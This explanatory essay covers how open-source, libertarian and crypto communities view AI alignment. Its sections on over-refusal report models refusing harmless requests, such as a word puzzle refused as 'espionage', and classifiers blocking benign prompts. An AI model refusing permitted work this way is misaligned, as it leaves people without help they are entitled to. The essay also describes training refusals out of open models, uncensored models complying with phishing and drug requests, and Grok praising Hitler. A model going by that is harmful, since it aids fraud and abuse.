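# How open-source and libertarian technologists see AI alignment research

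## The communities involved and the several meanings of "safety"

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. For years, few people paid attention to either. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments, newspapers and the boards of large companies took an interest, and people who know the technology well began to oppose both alignment and safety work. Many of those who build and run open AI models, work in cryptocurrency or write in defence of free speech now see "AI safety" as another name for censorship, corporate advantage or state control.

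Neither these critics nor the researchers they criticise form a single movement. They disagree in part about power and risk, but part of the dispute, perhaps a large part, arises because people use the words "open" and "safety" to mean different things.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights until it predicts the next piece of text well. The trained model can continue almost any document, including a sonnet or a recipe for poison.

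A second and much shorter round of training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Refusals come largely from this stage. If the raters favour a polite "I can't help with that" over a real answer to certain requests, the model learns to give that reply, sometimes also to harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Companies often add filters, separate programs on their own servers that check what enters and leaves the model.

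Who holds the weights therefore matters a good deal. The weights of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, stay on the company's machines, and the company can quickly tighten or loosen the refusals. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further to behave differently. A learned refusal is only a pattern in the weights, so a user with some skill can train it away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

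### What "open" means

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is the usual authority on what "open source" means. Its definition of open-source AI sets out four freedoms, derived from the older free-software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Because the freedom to study a system is of little use without its components, the developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

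*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* compromises on data. Developers must describe all the training data and say where to find whatever is public or for sale, but they need not release data they cannot share. In its answers to questions about the definition, the Open Source Initiative argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Developers who want a stricter definition reply that nobody can rebuild a model without its training data.

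An open-weight release satisfies only part of this standard. Katie Steen-James repeated the distinction in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), published in September, when open-weight models were in the news and scores of businesses had endorsed them. Someone who has the weights can run the model at home for the price of hardware and electricity, choose an outside host, or train the model further on private data, but cannot fully investigate why it gives a particular answer without the training code and data. As an example of what full openness allows, she cites researchers who inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and then tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. An alignment researcher could well want to run the same kind of experiment, which is one reason to doubt that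 openness and alignment research are inherently opposed.

However, the freedom to use a model for any purpose does conflict with safety work, because it includes harmful purposes. This is true whatever the politics of the person defending it. A licence that forbade users to design weapons with a model would fail the Open Source Initiative's test. An open-source developer may detest that use and still think that criminal law, rather than a licence, is the right way to stop it.

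### Who the critics are, and where they differ

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that hobbyists who run models on their own computers value control, privacy and models without "paternalistic" filters. Many care more about what they can do with a model than about whether it meets a formal definition of open source. These users are content with a free model from Meta or a Chinese company. The Open Source Initiative would welcome the release but not call it "open source".

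The foundations and professional developers of the open-source world predate these debates, and much of that world is not libertarian. They want a commons that no vendor can close. Some of their arguments take regulation for granted, where a libertarian would be more likely to question it. On its page about open weights, the Open Source Initiative warns that publishing only the weights may not satisfy new laws on fairness, privacy and explainability, and it recommends full openness because that makes compliance easier to prove.

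Crypto builders work on digital money and other systems that run across many independent computers, so that no single party can block a payment or shut the network down. Some want to train and run AI the same way. They tend to distrust a well-meaning operator almost as much as a malicious one, since the operator may change.

Free-speech writers and libertarians often appear together in these debates, but their principles diverge over the limits companies place on their own chatbots. A strict libertarian objects to coercion by the state and does not object in principle to a company limiting what its product will say. A writer who cares most about open discussion may find those limits as troubling as a government's, especially if a few companies serve most of the public.

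Finally, accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible. The best-known group, effective accelerationism or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in late 2022. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, lists the group's main fears as Orwellian government power, rules that protect established companies from smaller rivals, and losing cures and discoveries to delay. (Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.) Fewer people use the e/acc label now than in 2024, and Justen thinks much of the movement's spirit passed into the "Tech Right", the investors and officials around the Trump administration who oppose AI regulation.

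All these groups dislike gatekeepers, but they do not share a common programme. If a closed laboratory raced ahead without any regulation, accelerationists would have what they asked for and libertarians would have little to complain about. Hobbyists and open-source developers would gain nothing they could download, and crypto builders would face the concentration of control they set out to prevent.

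### Four senses of "safety"

A product manager who calls a chatbot safe often means that it will not insult customers, repeat slurs, write pornography or hand out reckless medical advice. These content limits protect some users and the company's reputation. People disagree along political lines about what counts as biased or offensive, so free-speech writers who attack "safety" are mainly objecting to content limits.

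Misuse prevention aims to stop people who already intend serious harm from using a model to help them build a chemical weapon, carry out a cyber-attack or commit fraud. Hardly anyone in the debate defends these acts. People disagree about how much a model adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere, and about how much the restrictions burden everyone else.

Controlling very capable AI is a different problem, because it could cause harm that nobody intended. The worry is that a system might pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, deceive the people supervising it, or resist their attempts to correct it. Alignment research in the strict sense addresses this problem. These failures are separate from rudeness, so a model that refuses every rude request could still have them, and one that swears could in principle be free of them.

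"Safety" can also mean national security, which covers a state's interests in protecting its networks, keeping ahead of rivals, checking foreign models for hidden functions, and using AI in its own forces. This sense overlaps with misuse prevention on biological weapons and hacking, but a defence ministry may want for itself an ability that a safety researcher would rather nobody had.

Ordinary users may find the four meanings of "safety" hard to tell apart, since a request for a nerve agent and a request for an off-colour joke may both get the same apologetic refusal. The techniques overlap too. Justen describes Paul Christiano, a leading architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a prolific poster on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed the dangers of superhuman AI long before the subject was respectable. Companies later used the same method to set content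 limits. Critics who say that alignment research produced the technique used to make models refuse requests are therefore partly right about the history, whether or not the conclusions they draw from it are correct.

The people behind the different senses of "safety" do not form a single lobby, though a hobbyist irritated by a chatbot's lecture has no particular reason to know that. Justen separates the AI safety camp, which grew out of LessWrong and the philanthropic movement called effective altruism, from an "ethics and bias" camp that emerged in the mid-2010s from research on unfair facial recognition and sentencing software. One of the leading figures in the ethics camp is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020. Members of this camp have complained that speculation about catastrophe draws attention away from harms happening now. Justen says they also tend to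 dislike AI products far more than people in the safety camp, who generally like technology.

### Governments drop the word

Officials ran into the same ambiguity, and in 2025 several of them dropped the word "safety". Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute less than two years earlier. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) lists among the institute's original subjects the risk of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, which falls under misuse prevention in the terms above, and the possibility that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, which falls under control.

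On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted in the release that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. If both were right, the government was ruling out work that had never been the institute's main focus.

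Ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament by Kyle (2025), touched on all four senses. He denied that the team's work focused on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He said it dealt with weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he linked all of this work to national security. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

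Observers interpreted the change differently. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned". For critics of the change, the main news was that the agency had dropped its focus on bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the AI industry, pointed instead to the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it saw as a sign that Britain was turning to military and security uses of AI.

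The American case shows most plainly how a speaker and a listener can understand "safety" differently. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department said the new body would make voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in rival countries' systems. A researcher who speaks of "AI safety" in government commonly means such tests, which have nothing to do with what a chatbot may say about politics. Lutnick took the term, or chose to take it, to mean limits on content.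 He named no instance of censorship by the old institute, and he kept the tests.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, also changed its name in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

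In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that the renamed centre, CAISI, still had no permanent leader and had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Khanna treated censorship as something a government tester should expose, while Lutnick had used the same word for something he believed government bodies had been doing.

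### A shared ancestry in the 1990s

Alignment research and libertarian technology culture share an ancestor, or at least a meeting place, in the Extropian movement. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. They discussed life extension, nanotechnology, mind uploading and superhuman AI. The magazine listed libertarian politics among its topics from the first issue, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, and "spontaneous order", meaning voluntary, decentralised coordination, became one of the movement's principles. An *Observer* cover story by McClellan (1995), *The Tomorrow People*, introduced the Extropians to British readers as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

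The cypherpunks, a looser group of privacy activists and programmers, organised in 1992 around cryptography, the mathematics of secret communication. Eric Hughes and Tim May called the first meetings. That November, May described the new list to the Extropians in May (1992), *Cypherpunks List*. It had about a hundred members, including several active Extropians. Members were working on digital cash, encrypted email and anonymous remailers, servers that forward a message without revealing who sent it. Hughes and Hal Finney had already built a remailer. May wrote that the members shared roughly the same goal, though some were "Libertarians (naturally)" and others were socialists, Marxists or AIDS activists. In early 1993 he estimated that about half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth was liberal or leftist. A sizeable minority were therefore not libertarian, though later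 writers often treat the whole group as if it were.

Kane's *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a list of notable Extropians that includes Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo. It also includes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to make AI risk a subject of study. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* counts Finney, Dai and Szabo as likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction, and Dai still hosts a public archive of the Extropians mailing list.

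In a September 1998 debate about superhuman intelligence, Finney (1998), who later became a Bitcoin pioneer, granted that such minds might be to us as we are to ants. But he pointed out that ants can successfully predict some human behaviour, so humans might still draw simple conclusions about what such minds would do. Whether people can predict the behaviour of a system much cleverer than themselves remains one of the central problems of alignment.

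The political disagreement was there as well. More had written that libertarianism was not a defining idea of the Extropian principles, but that nobody could uphold spontaneous order while wanting an all-powerful central state. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) responded by asking whether someone could be an Extropian if they favoured a worldwide dictatorship because they believed nothing else was likely to prevent a nanotechnological disaster that would end life on earth. If AI replaces nanotechnology and the milder "international regulation" replaces "dictatorship", the question is close to the one that divides the two camps now.

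It is less clear how much this ancestry explains. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits the Extropians list with many important ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. His timeline also shows that the main worries are older. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good was already writing about runaway machine intelligence and the need to give it goals friendly to humans. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians cannot easily establish who first proposed what. The open-source movement descends from free software, as its four freedoms show, with no obvious influence from either list.

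The members' views diverged. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, intended for people across the political spectrum. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, More himself moved away from the libertarian strand and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle still opposed to authoritarian control.

Yudkowsky's views changed the most. Around 1998 he declared that the interim meaning of life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible", the Singularity being the point at which superhuman intelligence transforms the world. An e/acc account could post the same statement today. By 2001 he was writing about how to design a benevolent AI, and Justen reports that Yudkowsky never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2010 he nonetheless introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind, one of them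 a fellow Extropian, to the libertarian investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding within weeks.

In January 2026 More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, met online to argue about AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who places himself firmly on the pro-AI side, records that More stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and it might help. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Vita-More told the others that they had known each other for decades and were not aligned.

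## Model refusals and the demand for uncensored models

The Extropians argued about thinking machines that nobody had yet built. Since late 2022, anyone with a web browser has been able to try something like one, and many people first notice a safety policy when a chatbot declines their request. If the request was harmless, some users conclude that the company thinks it knows better than they do, and some of them look for a model they can run and control themselves. Researchers have measured refusals fairly well, but they know much less about how many people take offence or how many of those then switch models.

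### How harmless requests meet a refusal

Some refusals of harmless requests come from a model's own training, but in 2023 refusals also spread from one model to another. Small developers trained many open models on answers they had collected from ChatGPT, including its refusals.

Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) gives an example from the data used to train WizardLM, an open model. The request was a word puzzle in which the model had to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of quotations about success. The answer in the data was a refusal, on the ground that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". Because the data was generated with ChatGPT, a hobbyist running the model on his own computer could run into OpenAI's limits even if he had never opened an OpenAI account.

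The wording of a refusal may annoy people as much as the refusal itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models justify declining harmful requests, found that most of them relied mainly on ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time. Three older models usually gave no reason. These were GPT-4o, which gave none in 92% of cases, and two of Meta's Llama models. An ethical reason implies that the person asking has done something wrong, which is fair if they wanted help with a violent crime but insulting to a novelist. This is a guess about how users react, since the study examined models' replies to harmful requests. The moral tone is not new, as the spy puzzle shows.

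### Over-refusal then and now

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. In August 2026, Jordan put 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two other models judged each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both judges agreed.

Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on the older tests. The six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. They refused 1.7% or less of the prompts in two similar sets, OKTest and CoCoNot. Newer sets concentrate on harmless prompts that models still tend to refuse. The six models refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. These rates are higher than ordinary users would meet, because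 the prompts were selected for difficulty.

The low figures exclude blocks by the companies' external filters, which Jordan logged separately. Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 790 prompts across the whole collection, and a company classifier blocked another 794, including 517 from the sets labelled harmless. On OR-Bench-Hard, the model refused 6.2% of prompts and the classifier blocked a further 17.4%. A company can therefore train a model to refuse less but lose much of the improvement to an over-sensitive filter. The other five models had far fewer such blocks, and two had none at the input stage.

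Automatic counts can also mislead when a model opens with a phrase that sounds like a refusal and then answers anyway, as GPT-5 mini often did. A search for such phrases put its refusal rate across all prompts at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%.

Jordan did not test any models that existed in 2023, so the size of the improvement since then is uncertain. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared successive releases of models that handle both images and text, offers some support for a downward trend in refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than their predecessors. Mistral's Pixtral models changed only slightly, and one Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused a little more often than the version before it. But the study tested for harmful output, and a model that refuses fewer harmful requests may also refuse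 fewer harmless ones, or it may simply have become less safe.

In some specialised fields, a low refusal rate is not good in itself. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models built around 141 prompts about biological research, therefore includes a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse. Each asks for usable help towards an explicitly harmful goal and gives no medical or defensive purpose. A model that answered every prompt would score very well on a test of over-refusal but fail on these 15.

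Someone who formed an opinion of chatbots in 2023 and has not looked since is probably out of date about everyday questions.

### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Hartford wrote his essay because people kept asking how he had made his uncensored models, and he began by explaining why he thought such models should exist. The models are now obsolete, but the essay is still a useful record of what an early builder believed, and it is more moderate than its title suggests. Hartford thought OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He called it unarguably good for a popular public chatbot to resist answering dangerous questions, and he accepted that companies needed legal and political protection. He objected that every other model seemed to be inheriting the same alignment, which he described as American in culture and progressive in politics.

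The first of Hartford's four arguments was that people differ. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have a model that suits them, he wrote, and even if there were one correct alignment, there was no reason it should be OpenAI's. A reader commented that anyone who tries to correct a model's bias may only replace it with their own. This is a good objection to calling such a model neutral, though Hartford could answer that he was asking for a choice of biases.

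Second, refusals interfered with legitimate uses. Novels contain murderers and torturers, and a writer may want help with them. Hartford likewise defended erotic role-play as a legal use, whether or not other people approve. He also defended curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one. That last example is the weakest, since a model cannot tell who is only curious and who intends to build a bomb.

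Hartford's third argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He saw no reason why a program on his own machine should argue with him when his toaster does not. The argument applies only to models that people run themselves. It gives a user no claim on ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so Hartford could consistently defend both OpenAI's right to restrict its service and his own right to an unrestricted model at home. The argument does not account for effects on other people. Hartford held that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife or a car. But societies restrict some objects that people keep at home, and the comparison cannot show whether a language model belongs among them.

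Finally, he argued that people who want to add their own values to a model need one that does not already contain somebody else's. He called this "composable alignment". So, at least in this essay, he objected to who does the aligning rather than to alignment itself.

Hartford also had GPT-4 write a rebuttal to the essay, which he published. Its first objection was that he had failed to account for the risk of misuse. Hartford acknowledged that both sides had some validity but said his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct".

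### What the forum study did

While Hartford was one developer, Lee and colleagues studied a much larger group, the users of r/LocalLLaMA, in a paper published in June 2026. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. This period runs from the first of Meta's Llama models to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best closed ones. They removed automated posts, empty remarks and anything users had deleted.

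There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers used topic modelling. Software converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its content, then groups posts with similar lists. This produced 56 topics, from which the team picked 23 relevant to its questions. It took the most heavily commented posts in those topics and dropped any about closed models only, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. That left 55 posts on openness and reasons for adopting open models, and 79 on how members build things together. The first author then read the discussions and marked passages with themes, revising the list of themes along the way. The rest of the team met regularly to question the results.

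Members who brought up censorship mostly opposed it. One compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. They wanted to set their own safety standards, and open-weight models let them do so. Some thought censorship made models worse at reasoning, because people produce sexual material in ordinary life and a model that avoids it misses part of human behavior. Others valued uncensored models as a more accurate picture of humanity, including its unpleasant side. They mentioned uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play, which several defended as a harmless outlet and a better alternative to conventional pornography.

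Lee and colleagues report that members saw little risk from misuse. Members argued that scammers and other bad actors will exist whatever models are available, so restricting models would not solve the problem. They said restrictions might make things worse, because if trusted websites stopped hosting open models, people would download them from anonymous sources, where someone could have tampered with the files.

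Members were even more suspicious of regulation. They thought that some proposed rules, including the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 bill, could not work for a model that anyone can copy. Many also saw "safety" as a front for regulatory capture, in which large companies would use the rules to shut out smaller rivals. One member predicted that "AI safety" laws would reserve good training data for big corporations, and said their real aim was censorship and surveillance. Some also saw releasing model weights as a defence against future bans, which a government could hardly enforce once the weights were on thousands of hard drives.

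### How much of the discussion was about censorship

The appendix gives the number of times the coder applied each theme in the material on openness and adoption.

| Theme | Times coded | Largest sub-theme |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 314 | Regulation (85) |
| Tinkering | 284 | Building open tools (219) |
| Cost | 144 | Economies of scale (54) |
| Privacy | 129 | Sensitive data (89) |
| Profit | 114 | Openness as a business strategy (94) |
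| Data | 66 | Data licensing (27) |
| Role-play | 42 | Approval of role-play (24) |
| Censorship | 34 | Opposition to censoring models (26) |
| Independence | 28 | Avoiding dependence on one supplier (12) |
| Robustness | 28 | Reliability (24) |
| Performance | 23 | Open models better than closed ones (12) |
| Risk | 20 | High and low perceived risk (14 each) |
| Offline use | 18 | Offline use (18) |
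| Politics | 13 | Democracy in AI development (13) |

Censorship accounts for 34 of 1,257 codes, or less than 3%. Adding all the role-play codes brings the share to about 6%. Regulation alone came up 85 times. In these threads, at least, distrust of "safety" seems to come more from fear of new laws than from irritation with chatbots.

Lee and colleagues write that the academic worry about irreversible release "does not resonate with the community", yet the coder marked high perceived risk exactly as often as low. The sample comment for high risk concerns companies that sell artificial companions and harvest their customers' data, so the two groups may not have been discussing the same danger. Even so, 14 codes are weak evidence for what a forum of this size believes. Oddly, the theme's total is 20, although its two sub-themes add up to 28.

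The post and comment counts are also inconsistent. The methods section first gives 134 posts and 2,270 comments, but later describes a final sample of 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The 2,270 comments may be only those that the first author coded, but the authors do not explain the difference.

The study's method limits its findings more than these slips do. Heavily commented threads are likely to be the ones where people disagree or complain, while a post about a model that works well may get only a few replies. A single coder decided what belonged under each theme. The 5,647 users in the larger sample make up 9.2% of the forum's commenters and were not randomly selected. Reddit users also tend to be young and male. The counts therefore show roughly how often topics came up in busy discussions, but not what share of members hold a view, let alone what share of people who use open models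 do. The data also end in January 2025, before most of the models in the recent refusal tests came out.

### Privacy, cost and reliability

The other reasons for running a model at home are mostly practical. One member worked with a tool that lets therapy patients talk through their feelings between sessions, and needed to keep the patients' words off other companies' servers. Others did not want to send their code to an American company that was "getting rich off my data". People with these concerns would want a local model even if ChatGPT never refused anything.

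Reliability is another reason to prefer a model stored on one's own hard drive, since its weights stay as they are. The owner of a closed model can change it overnight, and an early ChatGPT user complained that updates had repeatedly broken work that used to run well. Like the complaint about censorship, this is arguably about control, but this user was upset that the model had changed, regardless of what it permitted.

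Forum members disagree about whether running a model at home saves money. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments models read and write) had cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Another worked out that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model continuously for six years before it cost less than paying OpenAI for the same work. People who already own a powerful graphics card for other reasons can experiment for almost nothing, and many in the forum enjoy experimenting for its own sake, which probably explains why tinkering comes second in the table.

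Members also acknowledged that open models were harder to install and worse in many languages other than English. Some members used both kinds, keeping private material at home and asking ChatGPT everything else. Users' wish list for a future version of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, included looser content filters, support for more languages and the option of giving the model a personality. These users seem to see a strict filter as one product defect among several, which a company could fix without changing anyone's political views.

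### How many uncensored models there are

The number of uncensored models is another, rougher measure of demand. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study in the journal Future Internet, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for names and descriptions that suggested altered safety behaviour. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (project folders) from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times in total, though no figures were available for 837 of them.

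By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model of a size popular with home users, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, and the site held more than two million models in all. The download total is also not a count of users, because one user may download the same model several times. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include models built for storytelling as well as those altered to answer anything. Five accounts received 60.6% of the recorded downloads.

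Sokhansanj also tested whether "uncensored" was an accurate name for the models by giving 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts, which DeepSeek-R1 drafted and he revised by hand, included requests for phishing scripts, drug recipes and racist arguments. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts on compliance matched his in all but about one of a sample of 300. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, so "uncensored" is a fair but imperfect description. Model size made no clear difference to compliance.

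However, some of the "unsafe" prompts were unsafe only under Chinese law. One asked for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another for a post questioning the Communist Party's part in the Cultural Revolution. Sokhansanj reasonably included them to compare how models behave under different legal systems. But a free-speech critic would say that a model should write the poem, and the 80% average combines such answers with phishing scripts. Sokhansanj suggests that companies could offer alignment that varies with personal or community values, so that people who dislike the standard limits don't have to use a model with no limits. Hartford had asked for something similar two years earlier.

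Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different total in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identifying 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They reported an average of 15,461 downloads per model, while Sokhansanj's figures work out to about 5,500 per repository with a known download count. A gap that wide suggests that the two teams counted different things.

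The newest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original models from copies. It found 12,360 relevant repositories on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which fit more easily on home computers, and the rest were blends of several models or sets of training data. Counting every repository as a different model therefore overstates the number more than threefold. Production of originals has still grown quickly, from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

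10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built with these models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Hartford's Dolphin family powered 30% of the applications. The researchers classed 411, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They classed the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless, not even the document-processing programs. An AI model did the sorting in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

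If the figure of a quarter is roughly right, it counts against the view of forum members who see little risk in misuse. But it covers only published programs, and a malicious program does no damage if nobody uses it. It also leaves out people who download a model just to talk to it, who are perhaps the largest group and certainly the hardest to observe.

### The reception of OpenAI's open-weight models

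On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Hobbyists had associated OpenAI with closed models and refusals more than any other company, but now they could download its models and use them for almost any purpose under the licence. The smaller model could run on a good laptop.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, called safety "foundational to our approach to open models". OpenAI reasoned that it could not add protections to a released model or withdraw access once attackers had retrained it. It therefore tested whether the larger model reached OpenAI's threshold for dangerous ability, and reported that the standard version did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes catastrophic risk seriously, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that OpenAI had "caved under various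 pressures" and done something inherently dangerous.

The technology news site VentureBeat gathered reactions from X and blogs the day after the release and found opinion split almost evenly. Refusals were among the complaints. On SpeechMap, which tests whether models comply with politically sensitive and other contested requests, the larger model complied less than 40% of the time, close to the bottom among comparable open models. Some users also found it oddly reluctant to criticise China or Russia.

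More of the criticism was about quality. Teknium, the pseudonymous co-founder of a rival developer, Nous Research, called the release "a legitimate nothing burger" and posted a poem into which the model had inserted an equation. A researcher at another company thought it knew less about the world than good models a quarter of its size. The developer Kyle Corbitt found it excellent at the tasks OpenAI had trained it for and "really bad at everything else". Several people suspected, without having seen the training data, that OpenAI had trained it mostly on text written by other models. Some attributed this to fear of copyright claims and others to caution about safety. Those who blamed safety were making much the same charge as the forum members who believe that censorship spoils a model's reasoning.

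The gpt-oss models also received plenty of praise. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called them "very impressive" in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*. Opinions were only a day old when Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, sensibly asked people not to rush to judgement, since some early faults might lie with the companies hosting the models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, welcomed the return of such a well-known company to open releases. But he doubted that gpt-oss would do much to slow the spread of Alibaba's Qwen models, which he thought had advantages in usability, performance and variety.

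## The argument that alignment techniques are tools of censorship

Most hobbyists who complain about refusals object to limits that a company has already set. Other critics object more broadly to the techniques used to set them, whatever the current limits are. They argue that a method for making a model reliably follow chosen values works equally well whoever chooses them, and that only a few companies, and the governments with power over those companies, can choose. Because many people now get information from the models, each improvement in alignment, in their view, gives these few actors better control over what everyone else can find out and say.

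The fullest version of this argument comes from inside the field, in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* (2026). In it, Sarah Ball, an AI researcher in Munich, and Phil Hackemann, a political scientist, call alignment methods "dual-use", meaning that, like nuclear physics, they serve harmful purposes as readily as good ones. The paper won the prize for outstanding position paper in July 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

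### From training data to hidden instructions

Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts what users believe. Nearly all alignment changes what a model says, so they needed a narrower test for misuse. They consider alignment misused if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. They then go through the points at which a developer can intervene.

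The earliest technique is the choice of training data. Developers routinely remove duplicates, personal details and pornography, sometimes by a method as crude as counting obscene words. The same filters could remove accounts of a massacre. This is expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch, but a model cannot describe an event missing from its data unless somebody supplies the information later. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" material and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also built a "mainstream values corpus", a collection of approved text for training models.

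The later round of training is cheaper. A company that selects the raters can reward an ideology the same way it rewards politeness. Written guidelines make this even easier. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, the model criticizes and revises its answers using a set of principles, so a company can begin changing the model's values by editing a document. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is the most telling case in the paper, because a set of prompts to refuse is an ordinary safety tool and the regulator only had to change its contents.

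Once the model is in use, a company can place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, or filter the model's answers. Both methods are quick and cheap, and neither changes the model itself. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler. In China, Financial Times journalists watched a model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

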